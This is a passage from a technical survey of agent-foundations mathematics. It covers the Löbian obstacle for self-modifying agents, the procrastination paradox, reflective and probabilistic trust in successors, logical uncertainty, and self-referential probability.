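4. If T′ is the same theory as T, Löb's theorem turns each of these implications into T ⊢ G(b).

So before it could approve the successor, the agent would have to prove that every possible action is at least as good as the default. A sound theory cannot prove this if some action is worse. A stronger T′ doesn't help, because T′ proves everything that T proves and Löb's theorem applies again. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle in their 2013 draft *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*.

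The obstacle applies even when the agent leaves its code alone. In this model, that counts as rewriting the code into an identical copy, so the agent has no general proof that it will behave well tomorrow.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement, has the same problem and a second one. The machine cannot prove its own theory consistent, and if the theory is inconsistent, the machine might accept any plan after carrying on as it is, including, by luck, the best one. Fallenstein and Soares point out that it therefore cannot prove that any action is strictly better than carrying on.

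### A chain that runs out

The simplest way to avoid the problem is to give each successor a weaker theory. An agent that reasons in PA+10 has the consistency of PA+9 as an axiom, and for some safety claims this is enough. Suppose the successor controls the water level in a tank, the tank's behaviour is computable, and the successor proves in PA+9 that the tank never overflows. If the tank did overflow at step 500, PA could prove this by calculation, so PA+9 would be inconsistent. The agent's axiom rules that out, so the agent can rely on any such proof without seeing it.

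The PA+9 agent can approve a PA+8 agent in the same way, and so on down to PA. The agent that reasons in PA can still act, but it cannot approve a successor by this argument, so the chain ends after ten hand-overs. An agent that started from PA+1,000,000 and rewrote itself once a second would still run out of theories in less than twelve days. An agent could instead start with a theory that contains all of PA+1, PA+2 and so on, but its first successor would have to use PA+n for some particular n, leaving only n more hand-overs.

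A consistent theory can still be wrong about whether something will eventually happen. For example, PA plus □⊥ is consistent but can prove that a program halts when it doesn't. To cover such claims, each theory in a chain needs □A → A for every sentence A, where □ means provability in the theory below it. Fallenstein and Soares build such a chain on top of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. An agent that starts with T₇ can rewrite itself seven times before it reaches T₀, which is ZFC.

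In both versions the agent loses mathematical strength every time it improves itself. The fifth agent may be unable to use theorems that the first could use, even if it runs a thousand times faster.

### Chains without an end

Handing over to successors can continue forever if the agent accepts a limit on what it trusts. Fallenstein proved in 2013 that there is an infinite sequence of sound theories T₀, T₁, T₂, … in which each theory proves that every theorem of the next theory of the form "at every step t, such-and-such holds" is true, provided that a computer can check the claim for any given t. By the argument about the tank, it is enough for each theory to prove that the next is consistent.

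To build such a sequence, let Tₙ be PA plus the axiom "if x is the smallest number that codes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then PA+(x − n) is consistent". If ZFC is consistent, there is no such x, so the axiom is true and Tₙ is sound. To show that Tₙ proves the consistency of Tₙ₊₁, we reason inside Tₙ and consider two cases.

1. Suppose x exists. Calculation shows that x is larger than n, since none of the numbers up to n codes such a proof. The axiom then states that PA+(x − n) is consistent. That theory proves that PA+(x − n − 1) is consistent and can verify by calculation which number x is, so it proves the extra axiom of Tₙ₊₁. A consistent theory therefore contains Tₙ₊₁, which must be consistent too.
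2. Suppose x does not exist, so ZFC is consistent. ZFC proves that PA+k is consistent for every k, and therefore proves the extra axiom of Tₙ₊₁. Again a consistent theory contains Tₙ₊₁.

The chain counts down from x, as the earlier one counted down from 10, but x is never found and the count never reaches zero. The theories always stay at least as strong as PA. The drawbacks are that the approach needs an axiom nobody would adopt for any other reason, and that the trust covers only claims about every step.

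That limit is less severe than it looks. Fallenstein and Soares consider an agent that earns between 0 and 1 at each step and gives later steps less weight, with weights that have a finite sum. After any number of steps, the agent knows the most that a plan could still earn. "This plan is at least as good as the default" then means that, for every pair of steps m and n, the plan's earnings up to step m, plus the most it could earn afterwards, are at least the default's earnings up to step n. If these quantities are computable, a machine can check each pair, so the claim has the required form.

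Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed their own endless chains of agents. In one construction, parametric polymorphism, the agents reason with an unspecified number κ instead of a definite level such as 10. A reader of the forum post *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* objected that such a chain is effectively finite, because some agent will eventually discover that κ is too small to allow another successor. The reply was that no agent discovers anything about κ, so each can build the next.

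### The procrastination paradox

An agent that trusts its successors without limit can fail at a trivial task. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent whose goal is for a button to get pressed, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, the same code faces the same choice at the next step. Assume that its theory contains □A → A for that theory's own proofs. The agent can reason as follows:

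1. Suppose I wait. At the next step I will either press the button or wait again.
2. If I press it, the goal is achieved.
3. If I wait again, I will have found a proof that the button still gets pressed eventually.
4. What I prove is true, so the button gets pressed in that case as well.
5. Waiting is therefore fine.

The agent waits, and so does every later version of it, for the same reason. Nobody ever presses the button, although each agent has a proof that somebody will. Löb's theorem already shows that this theory is inconsistent, but the example shows how it fails in practice. Each agent's assurance that the button will be pressed depends on the next agent's, and no agent provides that assurance directly.

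The chain from T₇ to T₀ avoids the problem because it ends. The first seven agents may all wait, but the agent that reasons in T₀ cannot justify waiting, so it takes its default action and presses the button. An agent that uses ZFC throughout presses the button at once. Fallenstein and Soares therefore regard the Löbian obstacle as the solution to the procrastination paradox in ZFC, and they require that any fix for the obstacle not bring back the paradox.

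Suppose that each agent in an endless chain waits only if its theory proves that the button will get pressed if it waits. If all the theories are sound, these proofs are correct, so the agents cannot wait for ever. A forum post on open problems, also called *Vingean Reflection*, reports that one of the 2013 constructions, Marcello's Waterfall, procrastinates for ever. So its theories cannot all be sound. According to the post, parametric polymorphism and a modified design called the Consistency Waterfall both avoid the paradox.

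The paradox also depends on the agent's indifference to delay. If pressing loses a tenth of its value with each step, it is worth 1 now and 0.9 at the next step. A successor that does at least as well as pressing then guarantees only 0.9 in present value, so the agent has no proof that waiting is as good as pressing now. This is a good reason to prefer goals that discount the future, but it does not help an agent whose goal is for something to happen, no matter when.

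### A theory that asserts its own soundness

In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Weaver (2013) starts from a smaller problem. An agent asks an assistant to look for a proof of A, which would justify some action. The assistant works in the agent's own theory and reports that it has found one. The agent now knows that A is provable (□A), but it needs A itself, so it has to check the proof line by line even though it knows the check will succeed.

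Letting □A license whatever A licenses is an obvious patch, but it is not enough, because the agent might prove "A or □A" without proving either half. It might also prove that A(n) is provable for every n without being able to prove "for every n, A(n)". Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had asked whether some theory could always prove the general statement when it proves that every instance is provable. Weaver shows that no consistent theory of the usual kind can. Let A(n) be "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1". The theory can prove that every instance is provable, because if n codes no such proof, a calculation shows this, and if n does code one, the theory proves everything, including A(n). If the theory could prove the general statement, it would prove its own consistency.

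Weaver's remedy is a new predicate J, where J(A) means that A is assertible, i.e. that there is a perfect rational justification for asserting it. His axioms include A → J(A) but not J(A) → A, and they allow J to be moved across "and", "or" and "for every n". Weaver also gives up the law that every sentence containing J is either true or false, because together with the other axioms it would lead to J(⊥). A further axiom states that all the other axioms are assertible. One can then show within the theory, line by line, that every line of any of its proofs is assertible, so the theory proves the single sentence "everything this theory proves is assertible".

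If J(A) licenses whatever A licenses, the assistant's report is enough, and so is "A or □A". Weaver also proves that if the underlying arithmetic is sound, the theory never proves J(A) for a false arithmetical sentence A. This theorem makes it reasonable to act on J(A), but it is proved outside the system. The agent itself never infers "the tank is safe" from "it is assertible that the tank is safe". A designer who has read Weaver's proof might accept that, but the agent would still be relying on a rule it cannot justify.

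Approving a successor that acts on its own is harder, because the agent has to approve all the successor's judgements at once. Weaver has the first agent act when it can prove that its action makes the goal assertible κ₁ times over, written J(J(…J(goal)…)) with κ₁ copies of J. The second agent needs κ₂ copies, the third needs κ₃, and so on without end, where κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1, and so forth. When the second agent proves that its action makes the goal assertible κ₂ times over, the first agent knows that this conclusion is itself assertible, which adds one more J and gives the κ₁ copies the first agent needs.

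No ordinary whole numbers satisfy all these equations, since they would have to decrease forever. But a proof uses only finitely many equations, and any finite set of them has a solution. For example, the first thousand hold if κ₁ is 1,000. So the equations introduce no contradiction. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as some unspecified very large number, admits that the system is nonstandard, and doubts that the problem as posed has a standard solution.

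He also mentions a more modest option, in which the second program serves only as a theorem-proving assistant and the first agent keeps control of every action. This seems the better choice for a practical design, although the first agent has to approve each step and may be too slow to make full use of the second program.

### Giving up part of Löb's theorem

Löb's proof needs the derivability conditions, so one could look for a notion of belief that lacks one of them. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) examines the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which philosophers and game theorists use to model rational agents. The usual logic of belief assumes that the agent never believes a contradiction, and that when it believes something, it also believes that it believes it. Once the agent can also consider self-referential sentences, Löb's theorem applies to its beliefs,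 and the logic then proves that the agent believes a contradiction.

Ahrenbach drops the second assumption, B(A) → B(B(A)), which corresponds to the third derivability condition. The agent may then believe something without believing that it believes it. Dropping the assumption also lets the agent believe that its own beliefs are consistent, which an agent that believes only PA's theorems cannot do. Ahrenbach presents two such logics. Both also describe knowledge, written K(A), and keep the axiom K(A) → A and the rule that the agent knows every theorem.

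For knowledge, the repair does not work. Take a sentence N that is equivalent to "the agent does not know N".

1. If the agent knows N, then N is true, and so the agent does not know N.
2. The logic therefore proves that the agent does not know N.
3. This is equivalent to N, so the logic proves N.
4. The agent knows every theorem, so it knows N, which contradicts step 2.

Philosophers call this the knower paradox. The argument does not use the assumption that Ahrenbach removes, and he insists that a logic for human-like agents must allow self-referential sentences. Both logics are therefore inconsistent when used as he intends. The argument does not affect the belief operator alone, because beliefs can be false.

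An agent that acts only on proofs cannot use even the part about belief. If it believes exactly what PA proves, its designer cannot drop the third derivability condition, so a belief operator without that condition must describe a different kind of agent.

### Trust as a matter of degree

Fallenstein and Soares agree that a purely logical agent is unrealistic. Engineers don't approve software by proving that every conclusion it will ever reach is true, and real agents probably wouldn't either. Fallenstein and Soares defend the model because logic, though a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, is a natural one for reasoning about source code, and a self-improving system would probably use it when it needed very high confidence in some property of its next version. They also expect similar difficulties in frameworks that don't use proofs.

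An agent needs very high confidence in each rewrite because the risk of error accumulates over many rewrites. If each rewrite has a 99.9 per cent chance of preserving what matters, and the errors are independent, only about 37 per cent of agents will still preserve it after 1,000 rewrites. This supports the first ground, but it does not show that a successor must have a proof of general soundness. One can often prove a narrower property of a program, such as that it never writes to a certain part of memory, without relying on the program's own reasoning.

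A second objection is that trust may not need to be all or nothing. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's obstacle does not apply to agents who reason probabilistically. Armstrong did not show that such agents can approve successors like themselves. The paper sketches basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility, including several versions of updateless decision theory.

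Probabilities let an agent approve a successor without predicting its choice or assuming that any particular estimate it makes is correct. For example, an agent may have two possible actions and expect 5 from each. A successor with more time to think will make better estimates. The agent considers it equally likely that the successor will estimate the actions at 8 and 3 or at 2 and 7. If the agent takes those estimates to be right on average, it expects (8 + 7)/2 = 7.5 from letting the successor choose, rather than 5 from choosing now.

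The assumption that the estimates are right on average takes the place of □A → A, but it cannot always hold. Consider a sentence that is true exactly when the successor gives it a probability below one half. If the agent learns that the successor gives this sentence 0.7, it can conclude that the sentence is false, so it should not adopt 0.7 as its own probability. A probabilistic account therefore needs a form of trust that is slightly weaker than full agreement but still strong enough to act on.

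It also has to keep errors from adding up. An agent that accepts a total risk of 1 per cent over an endless chain could allow 0.5 per cent for the first hand-over and halve the allowance for each one after that. But later agents would then have to meet ever stricter standards.

Using probabilities instead of proofs does not by itself remove the procrastination paradox. Fallenstein and Soares report that it reappears in almost the same form in such a system by Paul Christiano and colleagues. To rule it out, the agent's probability that the button is ever pressed must equal the limit, as t grows, of its probability that the button is pressed by step t. An agent that knows all its successors will wait would then give both a probability of zero, and it would press the button itself.

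## Giving probabilities to mathematical sentences

With the payoffs used so far, an agent facing a program it cannot analyse should cooperate when p, the probability that the two programs compute the same function, exceeds one third. This rule does not specify how to assign p. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) illustrates the same problem with a simpler example, the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π. Most people would give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about one tenth, although the digit is a fixed fact and nobody has proved that π's digits are evenly distributed.

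### Coherence

Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, define coherence with two conditions. A function P that gives every sentence a number between 0 and 1 is coherent with respect to PA if

- P(A) = 1 whenever PA ⊢ A
- P(A ∨ B) = P(A) + P(B) whenever PA ⊢ ¬(A ∧ B).

It follows, for example, that P(¬A) = 1 − P(A).

Suppose A is "program X cooperates" and B is "program Y cooperates", and an agent gives A probability 0.6, B probability 0.7 and A ∧ B probability 0.2. Coherence requires P(A ∨ B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A ∧ B), which comes to 1.1. No probability can exceed 1, so the agent's probabilities are incoherent. A bookmaker can exploit this with tickets that pay 1 if a sentence is true and 0 otherwise, provided the agent will buy or sell each ticket at the probability it gives the sentence. The agent buys tickets on A and B for 1.3 and sells a ticket on A ∧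 B for 0.2, so it pays a net 1.1 for tickets that together return 1 if A ∨ B is true and 0 otherwise, and loses at least 0.1.

| | Agent receives | Agent pays out | Result after the 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 | −0.1 |
| Only X cooperates | 1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Only Y cooperates | 1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Neither cooperates | 0 | 0 | −1.1 |

The agent loses in every case. Any value for A ∧ B between 0.3 and 0.6 would have prevented this. With 0.4, for example, the four rows get probabilities 0.4, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1.

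Coherent probabilities always come from splitting a total of 1 among possible cases in this way. When P covers every sentence of arithmetic, the cases are the complete consistent theories that extend PA, where a complete theory contains either A or ¬A for every sentence A. Haim Gaifman proved this correspondence in 1964. Given a probability distribution over such theories, let P(A) be the probability of the theories that contain A. Every theory contains PA's theorems, so these get probability 1. No theory contains two sentences that PA proves incompatible, so their probabilities add. Conversely, given a list of all the sentences of arithmetic, a coherent P fixes a weight for each way of marking the first n sentences true or false, and the weight is 0 if PA rules that combination out. Marking the next sentence splits each weight in two without changing the total. The weights therefore determine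 one distribution over infinite lists of answers, which are complete theories.

A coherent probability assignment can give PA's consistency a probability of 0.9, but it must assign probability 0 or 1 to any claim about a particular digit of π, so Yuan considers coherence too strong for a reasoner with limited computing power. Logical induction weakens the requirement by restricting it to bets that an efficient bookmaker could find.

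### No program can compute coherent probabilities

Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, prove that no program can compute a coherent P, however long it runs. Such a program would take a sentence and a desired accuracy and return a fraction within that accuracy of the sentence's probability under P. It cannot exist because one could use it to build a complete theory that cannot exist.

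1. List all sentences of arithmetic, and let C be the conjunction of the sentences chosen so far. At the start, C is 0 = 0, which has probability 1.
2. Take the next sentence A on the list. By coherence, P(C) = P(C ∧ A) + P(C ∧ ¬A). Since P(C) is above 0, at least one of the two terms is too.
3. Compute both terms more and more accurately until one of them is certainly above 0. Choose A or ¬A accordingly, add it to C, and go on to the next sentence.
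4. The chosen sentences form a complete theory. PA never refutes C, because C would then have probability 0. For the same reason, the procedure never chooses the negation of a theorem, so the theory contains all of PA's theorems.
5. To find out whether the theory contains a given sentence, run the procedure until it reaches that sentence. The theory is therefore computable.

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, in Rosser's stronger form, rules out a computable theory of this kind. Suppose a program Q decides whether the theory contains a given sentence. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence D that PA proves equivalent to "Q outputs no when given D". If Q outputs no, PA can verify this by calculation and so proves D. The theory then contains D, and Q's output is wrong. If Q outputs yes, PA can verify that too and so proves ¬D, which means the theory contains both D and ¬D.

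The problem would also arise for a program that only approached P(A) from below. Running it on both A and ¬A would give lower and upper bounds that converge to P(A).

A program can still produce a sequence of guesses for each sentence that converges to a coherent P. For example, it can go through the list of sentences, accept each one unless it contradicts earlier choices, and revise those choices whenever it finds a contradiction. Each answer changes only finitely many times. Mercier and colleagues show that mixtures of theories built this way give probabilities between 0 and 1, but they consider the result useless in practice because nobody can tell how close the current guess is to its limit.

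So a modeller can have coherent probabilities that no program computes, or computable probabilities that are incoherent at every finite time. An agent that has to act needs computable probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that coherence in the limit does little to constrain these, because a program could give a theorem arbitrary probabilities until it finds a proof and then switch to 1.

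They therefore add requirements on the guesses made along the way. Suppose a fast program produces an endless series of triples of sentences, and PA proves of each triple that exactly one of its sentences is true. Then, for large n, the probabilities that the agent gives at stage n to the three sentences in the nth triple must add up to nearly 1, even if the proofs are far too long to find by that stage. An agent that meets this requirement picks up logical relations early, but the requirement constrains only the sums, so the individual probabilities need not reflect how often sentences of a given kind turn out to be true.

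### Ideal distributions and learning from examples

Even a distribution that no program can compute is useful as a target for approximation. The proposals differ mainly in how they connect a universal statement, "A(n) holds for every n", to its instances A(0), A(1) and so on.

Gaifman's condition requires the probability of the universal statement "for every n, A(n)" to equal the limit, as N grows, of the probability that A(0), …, A(N) are all true. The same condition was needed in the procrastination paradox, for the statement that nobody ever presses the button.

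Suppose a coherent P gives the universal statement a probability of 0.2, and the probability that the first n instances all hold falls towards 0.5 as n grows. As the agent sees more instances hold, its probability for the next one approaches 0.5/0.5 = 1, but its probability for the universal statement rises only towards 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The remaining 0.6 belongs to theories in which every instance A(0), A(1), A(2), ... holds but something that no numeral names is a counterexample. Gaifman's condition excludes these theories, so the limit is 0.2 rather than 0.5 and the agent's confidence in the universal statement approaches 1. An agent doesn't need the condition to predict the next case, but does need it to conclude that a program never fails.

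Gaifman's condition rules out uncertainty about sentences of arithmetic. Let A(n) be "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1". If PA is consistent, it proves each instance of A(n), so every finite conjunction of instances has probability 1. By Gaifman's condition, the sentence that PA is consistent then also has probability 1. Mercier and colleagues extend this argument one quantifier at a time and show that P must give probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one. By Tarski's theorem, no formula of arithmetic can define such a P, so no program can even converge to it. Only sentences with additional vocabulary, such as statements about observations, can have probabilities between 0 and 1.

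Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, combine Gaifman's condition with a principle they trace to Antoine Augustin Cournot, that only impossible events should have probability 0. They want this principle because evidence can never raise a probability that starts at 0. Its strongest form, which gives positive probability to every sentence that has a model, conflicts with Gaifman's condition. For example, "PA is inconsistent" has a model if PA is consistent, yet Gaifman's condition gives it probability 0. They prove that a weaker form is compatible with the condition, and that the two together let a reasoner confirm universal hypotheses from examples.

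They also propose extending a few given probabilities to all other sentences by picking the distribution that adds the least information to a chosen prior, as measured by relative entropy. If the prior treats the four cases in the betting example as equally likely and the agent knows only that P(A) = 0.6 and P(B) = 0.7, this method gives P(A ∧ B) = 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42.

In *Logical Prior Probability* (2012), Demski builds a theory at random. The process draws sentences one after another, with short sentences more likely, and keeps each one unless it contradicts those already kept. P(A) is the probability that A ends up in the theory. Provable sentences have probability 1 because the process eventually draws each of them and keeps it, since it never contradicts the others. Checking for contradictions is not computable, but a program can search for them for a limited time, backtrack when it finds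 one, and increase the limit with each new sample. The share of samples that contain A then converges to P(A).

If the process starts from PA's axioms, every sentence that PA does not refute has probability above 0, because it might be the first one drawn. This includes "PA is inconsistent", so the agent never becomes certain of PA's consistency, however many numbers it checks. *New report* (2014), a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announces a theorem by Will Sawin and Demski showing that fixing this creates another problem. Suppose a computable process has probabilities that converge, and it becomes certain of every true universal statement after enough examples. Under some further plausible assumptions, it will give arbitrarily low probabilities to some true statements of the form "for every n there is an m". The conjecture that there are infinitely many pairs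 of primes two apart has this form.

Demski's distribution also handles frequencies badly. In *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, a note from a 2013 workshop, Hahn credits Paul Christiano with noticing this. Let A(1), A(2), … be sentences that no axiom connects, and suppose an agent knows only that exactly 90 per cent of the first 10¹⁰⁰ are true. It should give each of these a probability of 0.9. But Demski's process draws the shortest sentences first and effectively tosses a fair coin for each. It reaches the limit of 10⁹⁹ false sentences after about 2 × 10⁹⁹ draws, and must then make all the rest true. So A(1) gets about 0.5, as does any other case with a short description. An agent that used this distribution to predict a simply written opponent would largely ignore how most programs behave.

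### The Benford test

*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) proposes a minimum standard for programs that assign probabilities within a time limit. The paper uses a sequence of numbers written 3↑ⁿ3. The first is 3³ = 27, and the second is 3²⁷ = 7,625,597,484,987. The third is a tower of exponents containing that many 3s, and probably nobody will ever know its first digit.

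All these numbers are powers of 3. The first digits of powers of 3 follow Benford's law, so the digit d occurs with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/d). The first digit of 3ᵏ is 1 exactly when the fractional part of k × log₁₀ 3 is below log₁₀ 2, and these fractional parts spread evenly between 0 and 1 as k grows. A program passes the Benford test if its probability for "the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is 1" approaches log₁₀ 2, or about 0.301, as n grows. A coherent P fails the test because PA proves or refutes each of these sentences, which forces P to give each one probability 1 or 0.

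A program that answers 0.301 to every question passes the Benford test, so passing isn't evidence that a program assigns good probabilities to other sentences. The 0.301 target also depends on a conjecture. Benford's law holds for the powers of 3, but very few of those powers have the form 3↑ⁿ3, and Garrabrant and colleagues assume that no quick method can predict the first digit better for some values of n than for others.

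Their generalised test replaces this one sequence with every sequence that looks like tosses of a biased coin. Suppose a program can quickly recognise the members of an infinite set of sentences, and PA or a stronger theory proves or disproves each one. Suppose also that a proportion p of them are true. The set is an irreducible pattern if, in every subset that a program can quickly select, the proportion of true sentences differs from p by no more than chance would explain. The allowed difference is larger for longer programs. To pass the test, a program must assign probabilities that approach p on every irreducible pattern.

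Hard-coding no longer works, but Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that passes. For each candidate probability, it compares pairs of short programs, Y and X, each of which picks out a class of sentences that includes the one in question. Y's class serves as an objection to the candidate and X's as a reply. The algorithm compares the candidate with the proportion of true sentences among those in both classes that it has already settled. A mismatch counts for more if there are many such sentences and for less if Y is long. A long X makes the reply weaker. The algorithm returns the candidate whose worst objection is weakest after the best reply.

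If the sentence belongs to an irreducible pattern, that pattern is a good reply to every objection against a candidate close to p and a decisive objection against any candidate that stays far from p. For the agent whose opponent has a hundred thousand lines of code, the classes would be earlier pairs of programs that looked like reformatted copies of each other. If 80 per cent of those pairs turned out to be equivalent and no quick check could identify which, the agent would use p = 0.8 and cooperate.

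The guarantee holds only in the limit, so the probability given to any particular sentence could still be poor. The algorithm is also far too slow to use, since it tries pairs of programs for every candidate. Garrabrant and colleagues did not know whether the algorithm's probabilities converge for sentences that the theory can neither prove nor refute. They also left open whether any program could both pass the generalised test and be coherent in the limit.

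### Estimates that arguments can revise

Mathematicians often use arguments to estimate how likely a statement is, without a record of similar cases. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, study arguments that treat two events as independent until someone finds a connection. For example, a random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, there would be about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes below N that differ by 2, and infinitely many such pairs overall. Known connections, such as the fact that x + 2 is odd whenever x is, raise the estimate by about 30 per cent.

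The same reasoning assigns probability 1 to there being infinitely many pairs of primes x and x + 1. But there is only one such pair, 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. The probability therefore accounts only for chance and leaves out the risk that someone will find a connection nobody has considered.

Christiano and colleagues want to turn this practice into a program called a heuristic estimator, which takes a quantity and a set of arguments and returns a best guess of its value. A small circuit shows what the estimator should do. The circuit's inputs, x, y and z, are random bits. One gate outputs 1 if x and y are both 1, another outputs 1 if y and z are both 1, and the circuit outputs 1 if both gates do.

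1. With no arguments, the estimator treats everything as independent. Each gate outputs 1 with probability ¼, so the estimate for the circuit is ¼ × ¼ = 1/16.
2. Someone points out that both gates read y. If y is 0, the circuit outputs 0. If y is 1, each gate outputs 1 with probability ½, and the two are now independent, so the circuit outputs 1 with probability ¼.
3. The revised estimate is the average of 0 and ¼, which is ⅛. This is correct, since only one of the eight possible inputs works.

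Random sampling of inputs fails to estimate the probability of a circuit's output when that output is rare. Distinguishing a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹² would take about 2²⁵⁶ trials, while an argument about the circuit's structure may tell them apart quickly.

Christiano and colleagues list six properties that an estimator should have. For example, the estimate for a sum should be the sum of the estimates, an estimator given a proof that a quantity is at least 0 should not estimate it below 0, and irrelevant arguments should not change the estimate. They know of no estimator with all six properties. The method they tried for accounting for chosen correlations sometimes returns probabilities below 0 or above 1.

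Valid arguments can mislead even an ideal estimator. Suppose A, B and C are each either 1 or −1, and the estimator estimates their sum as 0. A proof that A is 1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has doubled the error from 1 to 2. An opponent that chooses which arguments to supply can exploit this, much as a malicious supplier of valid proofs can make Slepnev's agent take the worse action.

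Christiano and colleagues want a heuristic estimator that responds to an argument itself, unlike methods that learn from past cases. A method that learns from cases would raise its probability that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two only after seeing similar arguments make good predictions. Responding directly to the argument would be a real advantage for an agent that meets an unfamiliar program only once, but for now only the methods that learn from cases have proven guarantees.

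*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator not be able to predict its own errors. If it estimates a quantity as 3 but also estimates that the true value exceeds its answer by 1, it should have answered 4. To meet this requirement, an estimator has to make estimates about its own output.

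## Letting a probability function speak about itself

An estimator that has to estimate its own errors needs a language in which it can refer to its own estimates. *Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2016) adapts an example from the philosopher Hilary Greaves that also requires such a language. Alice is up for promotion, but her insecure boss promotes only people who seem to lack confidence. She is bad at acting, so she will get the promotion if and only if her degree of belief that she will get it is below one half.

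A logician could design a language that cannot express such sentences. One option is a hierarchy of languages, each of which can mention only the probabilities of sentences in the languages below it. Another is to treat "the probability of … is at least r" as an operator, like "not", that attaches only to a sentence written out in full. Campbell-Moore (2015), in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, objects that neither approach can easily express "Annie is certain that Billy is unsure about something", which quantifies over everything Billy might be unsure about. If a language can express this and also contains arithmetic, the diagonal lemma gives it self-referential sentences. People can also refer to themselves by accident. A candidate for prime minister might announce that he has little confidence in anything the next prime minister says today, without knowing that he will be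 the next prime minister.

### Exact self-knowledge leads to a contradiction

We add to the language of PA a symbol for the agent's own probabilities. P(A) still denotes the number that the agent actually gives to A, and P⌜A⌝ is the expression inside the language that is meant to stand for that number. (PA has no names for real numbers, so strictly speaking the new symbol is a relation stating that A's probability lies between two given fractions.) By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence G, a probabilistic version of the liar, for which the theory proves

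G ↔ P⌜G⌝ < ½.

G has the same structure as the sentence "Alice will get the promotion". Suppose the agent is coherent and knows its own probabilities exactly. For every sentence A and every fraction r, it gives probability 1 to "P⌜A⌝ < r" if P(A) is below r, and to "P⌜A⌝ ≥ r" if it is not. There are two cases:

- If P(G) < ½, the agent is certain that P⌜G⌝ < ½. This is equivalent to G, so P(G) = 1, which is not below ½.
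- If P(G) ≥ ½, the agent is certain that P⌜G⌝ ≥ ½. This is equivalent to ¬G, so P(G) = 0, which is below ½.

Every possible value of P(G) therefore leads to a contradiction. So a coherent probability function cannot have this kind of self-knowledge, which philosophers call introspection.

### The reflection principle

Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász found a way to keep almost all of it in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013). Their reflection principle states that, for every sentence A and all fractions a and b,

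if a < P(A) < b, then P(a < P⌜A⌝ < b) = 1.

The difference lies in the strict inequalities. An agent that gives A a probability of exactly 0.5 must be certain that this probability lies between 0.49 and 0.51, between 0.4999 and 0.5001, and so on, but it need not be certain that the probability is at least 0.5.

For G, this leaves one possibility:

1. If P(G) < ½, the agent is certain that P⌜G⌝ < ½, so P(G) = 1, as before.
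2. If P(G) > ½, the agent is certain that P⌜G⌝ > ½, so P(G) = 0.
3. Both cases are contradictory, so P(G) = ½.

G is equivalent to "P⌜G⌝ < ½", so the agent gives that sentence probability ½ as well. The agent knows its probability for G to any number of decimal places, but not whether it is below ½. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* attributes the principle's consistency to this remaining doubt. If the agent were certain that its probability for G was exactly ½, it would be certain that G was false.

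### Why such a function exists

We still have to show that some coherent P satisfies the principle for all sentences at once. The proof starts with the set of all coherent probability functions for the extended language and shows that at least one of them describes itself correctly.

1. Take any coherent function P′. For every sentence A and every pair of fractions with a < P′(A) < b, write down the sentence "a < P⌜A⌝ < b". The resulting list describes P′.
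2. Let f(P′) be the set of coherent functions that give probability 1 to everything on the list. This set is never empty. The theory places no conditions on the new symbol, so one can interpret it as P′ and give probability 1 to whatever is then true and 0 to everything else.
3. A function P that belongs to f(P) satisfies the reflection principle.
4. Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which John Nash used to prove that games have equilibria, guarantees such a P under certain conditions. One is that mixing two members of f(P′) gives another member, which is true because any average of two functions that are certain of a sentence is also certain of it.
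5. The theorem also requires that f have no sudden breaks. If a sequence of functions P′ approaches a limit, and we pick a member of each f(P′) so that these members approach a limit too, the second limit must belong to f of the first.

The condition in step 5 holds because the inequalities are strict. If the limit of the functions P′ gives A a probability strictly between a and b, so do all the functions late enough in the sequence. The members picked from each f(P′) therefore assign probability 1 to "a < P⌜A⌝ < b" from some point on, and so does their limit.

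G shows what happens without this condition. If P′(G) is below ½, every member of f(P′) gives G probability 1, and if P′(G) is above ½, every member gives it 0. At exactly ½, the members of f(P′) can give G any value from 0 to 1. The graph of these values is a horizontal line at height 1, a vertical drop at ½, and a horizontal line at height 0. The diagonal, where old and new values agree, crosses the drop at ½. Exact self-knowledge would remove the drop, and the diagonal would pass through the gap without meeting the graph.

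The theorem does not provide a way to find P. Starting with a guess and repeatedly replacing it with a function that describes the previous one fails for G. If the first guess gives G a probability of 0.3, the next gives it 1, then 0, and the values keep alternating between 1 and 0. No program can compute P, because P is coherent and Mercier and colleagues' result rules out computing any coherent function for arithmetic.

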